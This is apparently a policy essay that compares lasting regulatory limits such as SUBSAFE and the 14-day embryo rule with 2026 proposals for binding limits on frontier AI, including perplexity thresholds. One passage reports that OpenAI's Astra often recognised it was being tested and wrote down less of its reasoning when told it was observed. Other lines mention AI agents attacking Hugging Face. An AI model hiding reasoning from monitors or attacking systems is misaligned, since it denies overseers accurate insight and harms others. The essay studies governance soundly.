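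The 14-day limit on growing human embryos hardly restricted researchers at first. International Business Times UK's *UK Scientists Advocate for Comprehensive Review of 14-Day Rule on Embryo Research* calls it largely theoretical in 1990, when nobody could grow embryos for that long. In 2016 two teams, one of them in Cambridge, kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and then ended the experiments. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, laboratories now destroy embryos on day 14 because the law requires it. The rule has therefore held for about ten years since it began to affect research, and those years are better evidence of its strength than the 26 before them.

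### Mitochondrial donation, one patient at a time

Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, incurable disease. In the technique used in Britain, doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg. They then remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA, so the child inherits mostly healthy mitochondria.

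Parliament approved regulations permitting the treatment in 2015, after several scientific reviews. The HFEA licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017, and one of its committees must approve each patient. The HFEA reports that it had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025, in each case because the family had no other option. As with methyl bromide, an available alternative rules out an exception. Many women with the condition can instead have their embryos tested and use those with few faulty mitochondria.

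In July 2025, Newcastle Hospitals announced that seven women had given birth to eight babies, none of whom showed signs of mitochondrial disease. The HFEA counts 25 women who had begun treatment, while BioNews' *Mitochondrial donation* reports that doctors had used the eggs of 19. BioNews' *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* reports that three children had other health problems, which doctors treated successfully and which did not appear related to the technique.

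The eight babies born without the disease are an encouraging but limited result. Even if the treatment failed in 31% of births, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of this outcome. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that three of the babies had 5%, 12% and 16% faulty mitochondrial DNA respectively, and thought that a baby would eventually be born with enough faulty DNA to cause illness. Because one clinic treats all the patients and follows the children, the HFEA can learn of such a case while few families are at risk.

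### Pressure to move to 28 days

The HFEA now wants Parliament to loosen the 14-day limit, citing scientific advances since 1990. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that studying embryos beyond 14 days could help explain miscarriage and genetic conditions. Thompson, in *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, argues that the law should be more flexible as science changes. A Nuffield Council inquiry was due to report in autumn 2026, according to HFEA (2026).

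None of this is evidence that growing embryos for longer is less objectionable than people thought in 1990. By the definitions used for AI limits, an extension would be erosion. But those definitions fit badly here, because the 14-day limit was never an estimate of danger. It was a compromise between people who valued the research and people who objected to any use of embryos, and Parliament can reasonably strike a new one. Because the number is in an Act, it has to do so in public. (Scientists can also study embryo-like structures grown from stem cells, which generally fall outside the Act, so this rule too has a growing area it does not cover.)

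### The three limits compared

| | Methyl bromide | SUBSAFE | Embryos and mitochondrial donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of the authoriser | Other countries decide, with advice from a technical committee | Separate from the submarine's manager, but inside the Navy | A statutory regulator, with Parliament alone able to change the 14-day limit |
| Cost of refusal | Lower yields or dearer methods for growers | A submarine that is late or cannot dive deep | Slower research, or a family without the treatment |
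| Available substitutes | Other fumigants, steam or growing without soil, for most crops | Other submarines, or shallower dives | Animal studies, embryo testing, donated eggs |
| Number of actors | 12 applicants since 2005, counting the EU as one | One navy and its suppliers | One clinic for mitochondrial donation and a small number of laboratories |
| Ease of detecting a breach | Easy for declared trade, hard for hidden stocks and mislabelled uses | Usually easy from records, unless someone forges them | Easy in licensed laboratories, where inspectors can check dates |
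| Penalty | Mostly diplomatic pressure, plus domestic penalties | Loss of certification | Up to ten years in prison, and loss of the licence |

The penalties vary greatly, so a severe one does not seem essential. But in all three cases the applicant needed someone else's agreement, and most people who were refused had a tolerable alternative. Few parties could apply, so reviewers could examine each case and remember what the last applicant had been required to show.

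Studying only limits that lasted cannot prove that these features made them last. Suppose 100 limits have an independent authoriser and 100 do not, and ten in each group survive for 30 years. Independence has made no difference, but someone who studied only three survivors with independent authorisers would think it had. The regulator in the Davis-Besse case was also formally independent, but it let the reactor keep running.

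Comparing each limit that lasted with a similar one that failed gives better evidence than looking only at those that lasted. The EU's emergency permits for banned insecticides had a test similar to the one for exemptions under the Montreal Protocol, but the permits became routine. Each EU government applied the test to its own farmers, while governments under the Protocol had to convince one another. NASA and the Navy both ran dangerous vessels under schedule pressure, but only the Navy took the power to waive safety requirements away from the managers responsible for the schedule. Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, but in both, the limit held better where the people who wanted an exception could not grant it.

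### Which features suit frontier AI

A limit is harder to keep for frontier AI than in these cases. Growers who used methyl bromide lobbied hard, but none had as much to gain from a single exemption as an AI developer has from a new model. An AI developer can also lose customers to rivals while its model is held back. The Navy does not lose customers when a submarine stays in port. A family refused mitochondrial donation may suffer greatly, but it cannot go to a rival clinic in Britain for the treatment.

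AI also changes much faster. Methyl bromide was the same molecule in 2024 as in 2005, so a committee could review it once a year and build on what it already knew. AI developers can release new models within weeks of one another, so an AI authoriser would need enough staff to act quickly on each significant one.

AI developers also lack tests as good as the Navy's. An engineer knows what pressure a pipe joint must withstand and can measure whether it does, whereas a model may behave differently once users give it new tools. Objective evidence can still show which version of a model the testers examined, which tests they ran and whether the developer changed the model afterwards. Such evidence would have prevented some of the uncertainty about what OpenAI's joint safety board had approved, but it would not show that the testers had looked for the right danger.

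AI developers can separate the person with the deadline from the person who can grant an exception, because this requires neither slow-changing technology nor perfect tests. A developer's product chief could choose among release plans that a technical authority had already accepted, such as a public version with filters or a version for vetted defenders. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, shows that such an authority can work within the organisation it oversees. But an internal authority would probably be weaker at an AI company, because the company bears only part of the harm its model causes, whereas the whole Navy suffers when a submarine sinks.

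It would also help if an authoriser could refuse only part of a deployment. The Navy can let a submarine with an unproven part sail at a shallower depth, which makes it easier to refuse full depth. An authoriser could similarly limit an AI model to a smaller group of users or fewer tools, or ban its use in training its successor. These limits would burden the developer less than withholding the model entirely, so an authoriser would be more likely to impose them when the evidence is unclear.

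The requirement to apply again would need some adjustment. To keep an exception, a developer might have to show progress on the missing safeguard, as governments had to show that they were looking for substitutes for methyl bromide. The exception would end with the model it covered and would not carry over to the next one.

A countable trigger such as Warnock's 14-day limit would make breaches easier to detect, but it can be a poor measure of danger. An embryo reaches day 14 at the same time in every laboratory, whereas two models trained with the same computing power can have very different abilities. A countable trigger could still determine which models need review, leaving the authoriser to judge how dangerous they are.

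A limit on releasing frontier AI models would be easier to check, because only a few companies can build the most capable ones and everyone can see a public release. Use inside a company is harder to detect, like hidden stocks of methyl bromide. Scientists can measure that gas in the air and notice when the declared amounts don't account for it, but nobody outside an AI company has a comparable way to measure what its staff do with an unreleased model. A limit on internal use would therefore depend on inspectors with access to the company's records.

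## Proposals for binding limits on frontier AI

No US law in force requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Scholars, senators and the heads of two AI companies have proposed rules that would, ranging from approval like that required for new drugs to a permanent ban. Most of their proposals leave at least one part of the limit unspecified.

### Approval regulation

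Under approval regulation, a company must run a minimum set of experiments on its product and may sell it only if a public agency licenses it based on the results. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examines whether this could work for frontier models.

They argue that approval suits a product with clear boundaries that one company controls and whose harms researchers can estimate before it goes on sale. It also helps if the harm falls mostly on the user. Most drugs fit this description. A tablet's chemistry does not change after approval, and a trial with 3,000 patients gives a fair idea of how often the drug damages the liver.

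Frontier AI is poorly suited to a system that approves one version of a product. A developer can retrain a model, or a customer can connect it to new tools, and either change can add abilities that the agency never tested. Requiring a new approval for every change would overwhelm the agency, but if no change required one, the approved version might soon be obsolete.

Many of the possible harms also involve Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can put a probability on them. A drug trial can count cases of a known side effect, but a test of hacking ability will not reveal a danger that nobody has thought of. Harm can spread from one user to many other people, so a small trial may reveal little about the effects of wide use. It is also unclear who should apply for the licence when one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third builds it into a product.

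Carpenter and Ezell object to copying the FDA too simply, not to requiring approval. They think officials could learn from other forms of AI regulation, and that better tests could remove some of the obstacles.

One way to avoid having to define the product is to regulate companies instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that triggers based on a model's characteristics, such as its training compute, quickly go out of date and would be hard for a regulator to keep current. They propose regulating large AI developers as a whole, as US law does with banks and insurers, whose products also change fast. A large developer could then not escape the rules by calling a model "not frontier", but a small newcomer with a dangerous model might fall outside them.

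The immaturity of the tests is a harder problem to solve. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that research alone might take decades to produce mature ones. He preferred that companies adopt rough commitments early and improve them as they learn. Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised their commitments several times, though not always because they had learned more about the risk.

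The FDA's history suggests that an agency can begin before its methods are ready. Congress required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of new drugs in 1962, but the agency did not define the phrase in detail until 1970. However, it had time to learn because the basic method of a controlled trial already existed.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would bar a developer from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme.

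According to Congress Docket, the bill covers any system whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the energy secretary could change the definition only with Congress's approval. The approval requirement would make it hard for an official to loosen the threshold quietly, but also to tighten it in time if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

The bill gives no one the power to authorise or refuse a model's release. If the department tested a model and found that it could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer could still release it, provided it had taken part in the programme and handed over what the department asked for. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the department would get no power to oversee developers, but predicts that the duty to provide information, backed by penalties, will grow into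 active regulation. The bill leaves stronger controls for later. It would require the secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and would require the programme to develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", according to the text on congress.wiki.

A developer that broke the rule would be fined at least $1m a day. Anthropic takes in about $183m a day at its third-quarter rate, so the minimum fine would be about 0.5% of its revenue. The bill also provides no new funding, and an understaffed programme would have to either test models less thoroughly or make developers wait longer.

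By June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on the bill since referring it to the Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. In September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

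Several rival bills would give officials more power over dangerous models but keep release as the default, so the government would have to establish the danger before intervening. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

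### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline of a law that would go further. Diario TI reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies and have five elements.

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber and national security dangers and for loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
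3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
4. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and companies could not train or deploy a model beyond them without matching improvements in safety.

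The power to block internal use and training would close the gap that most existing rules leave. The second element may not amount to a standing default limit, because if a regulator has to find a risk unacceptable before acting, a developer with inconclusive tests can go ahead. The fifth element comes closer, since it forbids crossing a threshold until safety has caught up, but much would depend on whether the company or the agency bears the burden of proof.

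The waiting period is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. The agency's power to extend it matters more than its length. At the invented speeds used in the earlier 14-day example, a 90-day wait would set researchers back nine days if the new model doubled their unaided speed, and 36 days if it tripled it. The wait therefore slows development most when a new model is a big advance, which is when testers most need time. But even a 36-day setback per model would not stop progress from speeding up, as Amodei's critics at CivAI complain.

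Critics also doubt that Anthropic wants such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies AI and law, agrees with many of the proposals but argues that people should judge the company by its lobbying. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make the five principles one of his top priorities, and wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Bullock says an easy test would be to write the bill that the essay describes and ask Anthropic to support it.

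### OpenAI's two principles

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles. The first would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require a developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it builds models beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

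The second principle puts the burden of proof on the developer before the model exists, so in form it is a standing default limit on development. But it lacks an authoriser. OpenAI wants shared standards, and Diario TI notes that the proposal gives government no specific role. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

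To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its model. OpenAI chose this criterion because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The test could be demanding, as OpenAI's own Astra shows. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If the standard had been in force in September, OpenAI would have had to explain why those results were good enough.

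### What perplexity measures

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) ÷ *n*

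Suppose a passage has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%. The model's log-perplexity on the passage is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) ÷ 3, or 0.92. Lower is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 100% would score zero.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published scores for the company's models on its internal code. The last column below converts each score into the geometric mean probability that the model assigned to the right token, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

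| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major new mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki argues that each of these seemingly small differences brought abilities nobody had specifically trained for. He wants developers to agree on a level that none will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

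Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would account for these improvements, at least those in pretraining.

But Pachocki admits that scores are hard to compare between laboratories, because each trains on different data and tests on different text. Scores also depend on how a developer splits text into tokens. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, the one that splits it into 250 tokens scores 0.80 and the one that splits it into 200 scores 1.00. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but not the difference in data. A model trained on a lot of code similar to the test would still look more capable than it was, and a company that wanted to stay within a limit could choose a test that its model did badly on.

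Perplexity also covers only pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was much better. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. OpenAI proposes to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and in a period like that one the limit would have to rely mostly on them.

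Pachocki raises two more difficulties. The score does not correspond to any task people care about, so it cannot show which dangerous ability will appear at a given level. Also, some text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows what the lowest possible score is. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large gain in ability, in which case equally spaced thresholds would be much too far apart.

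### A ban on superintelligent AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and no official could make an exception. Developers would have to pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, they would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

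The penalties are by far the harshest in any of these proposals. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could force a company to dissolve, which the bill's summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

The definition is not precise enough for penalties like these. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A later press release, reposted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that *exceeds* human performance, and in "most domains". A prosecutor could argue that the first wording makes models already on sale illegal. Neither definition specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or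 an expert.

The pause has no end date and lasts until the new department is ready. If Congress created the department but gave it too little money, the pause could last for years without anyone deciding that it should. This pressures the government to act, but it also gives opponents of AI an easy way to prolong the pause.

The Los Angeles Times described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the likely shape of any AI law is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump, who has resisted sweeping rules, could veto a bill. With 56 of the 100 Senate seats, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

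| | Risk Evaluation Act | Amodei | OpenAI | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | New models from frontier companies, plus thresholds with no values yet | Perplexity and other tests, with no values yet | "Advanced" AI for approval, superintelligence for the ban |
| Forbidden by default | Deployment without taking part in tests | Passing a threshold without matching safety gains; for 60 to 90 days, using a much more capable model to build its successors | Building models past a threshold without proof of safeguards | All advanced development until rules exist, then deployment without approval; superintelligence at all times |
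| Authoriser | Nobody, since taking part is enough | A qualified agency | Not named | A new federal department |
| Exceptions | No procedure for case-by-case exceptions | Safety work during the wait | Not described | None for superintelligence |
| Enforcement | Fines of at least $1m a day | Legal power to block models | Not described | Prison and forced dissolution |

### Who controls the regulator

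An official who can block any frontier model has power over some of the world's most valuable companies and, increasingly, over everyone who uses their products. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the weak point of Amodei's plan. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports his complaint that Amodei's lengthy writing about controlling AI never addresses how to control the officials. He also expects large companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out competitors.

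Amodei's plan partly addresses the second complaint by exempting smaller companies, so a start-up would face the rules only once it reached the frontier. But incumbents could still shape the thresholds to suit their own methods, and the agency would depend on their staff for expertise, as the FAA depends on Boeing's.

Anthropic's policy framework from June proposes that evaluators be rated and assigned to companies, so that a developer could not pick the least demanding one, according to The Decoder. This would partly address the problem of lenient inspectors. The Trump administration, by contrast, considered a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers supervise themselves (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such a regulator would have plenty of expertise but be especially open to capture by industry.

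Officials can also misuse their power, and the export controls on Fable 5 in June showed how much they already have. A statute could reduce this risk by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, but it would not stop a president from appointing someone who approves everything. The Sanders–Casar bill is especially vulnerable to this because a president can normally dismiss a cabinet secretary at will.

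LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a default limit on the government's own use of AI. Congress would prohibit certain uses, and the president would have to submit a detailed plan for each exception, which Congress would vote on as ordinary legislation. The general prohibition would stay in place. This would be slow, but it would stop the people who approve private models from freely deciding how the state may use them.

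### Developers outside the law

A US law does not bind a laboratory in China or people abroad who run their own copies of published weights. If American companies wait and others don't, someone with weaker safeguards might release the same dangerous model.

This objection is stronger the longer the wait. Amodei says US laboratories are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the example above, a 90-day wait delayed each model by 9 to 36 days, so it would take at least five generations of models to use up a six-month lead, if the Chinese laboratories kept up their pace. A ban or a long pause would use it up much sooner. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres, and he rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

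Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require an agreement with China, and compares it to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Inspectors could count the missiles covered by that treaty, and they could also count data centres and chips, but algorithms and published weights are much easier to hide or copy. The AI Futures Project, which has also proposed an international agreement, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting with domestic rules may still be good. A country that already enforces a limit at home has something specific to offer in negotiations.

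Models with open weights are harder to restrict. A law could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model and forbid data centres to host a foreign one, but it could not stop people from running their own copies. Every proposal therefore works best for models that need large and visible amounts of hardware. As the hardware needed for any given level of ability falls, a limit mostly provides a delay, during which defenders could fix the flaws that a new model would exploit.

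### Thresholds without numbers

Neither Amodei nor OpenAI gives a value for any threshold. The Risk Evaluation Act gives a precise number, but it measures the wrong thing. Supporters can reply that statutes usually leave such numbers to an agency, which can change them as the science improves.

But the law still has to settle what happens until the agency has chosen. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, development stops in the meantime, so delay hurts the companies and gives them a reason to help the agency finish. Under Amodei's fifth principle, no threshold would apply until the agency set one, so a company that disliked the likely number could gain by disputing it for years. Congress could avoid both problems by setting a crude provisional threshold, such as the act's 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and requiring the agency to review every model above it until better measures are ready.

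Some critics think the missing numbers are a sign of a deeper mistake. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse, and they recommend that governments try to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Their argument is strongest against a permanent ban, which would remain in place even if the danger turned out to be small, and weaker against mandatory testing, which is one of the main ways to reduce the uncertainty. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 have also made it harder to treat dangerous autonomy as a distant prospect.

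### Who would still lose by waiting

A law removes the competitive penalty for waiting only to the extent that it makes rivals wait too.

Under the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, no American company would lose ground to another, because they would all have to stop at once. Foreign competitors could still gain ground. The public would also face delayed medicines and lost productivity, as ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objected.

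Amodei's waiting period would remove most of the penalty for delaying the use of a new model in research. The leading company would wait first, but its rivals would face the same wait when they reached its level. A company could try to avoid the wait through many small advances, none of them counting as "much more capable", so the agency would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

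A power to block individual models works differently, because a company whose model is blocked still loses business to companies whose models are approved, but it would change which company loses. At present, a careful developer loses sales while it finishes its tests. If every release needed approval, developers with poor evidence of safety would wait longest, and good safety work would help a developer reach the market sooner.

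The Risk Evaluation Act would do much less. All developers would have to take part in the tests, but if one held back a model because of a bad result, the others would not have to do the same.

OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for shared standards. Such standards would remove that disadvantage if every serious rival followed them, but one company that refused or secretly cheated could bring it back. OpenAI says it already makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Published perplexity scores would reduce that uncertainty only if someone outside the companies could check them.
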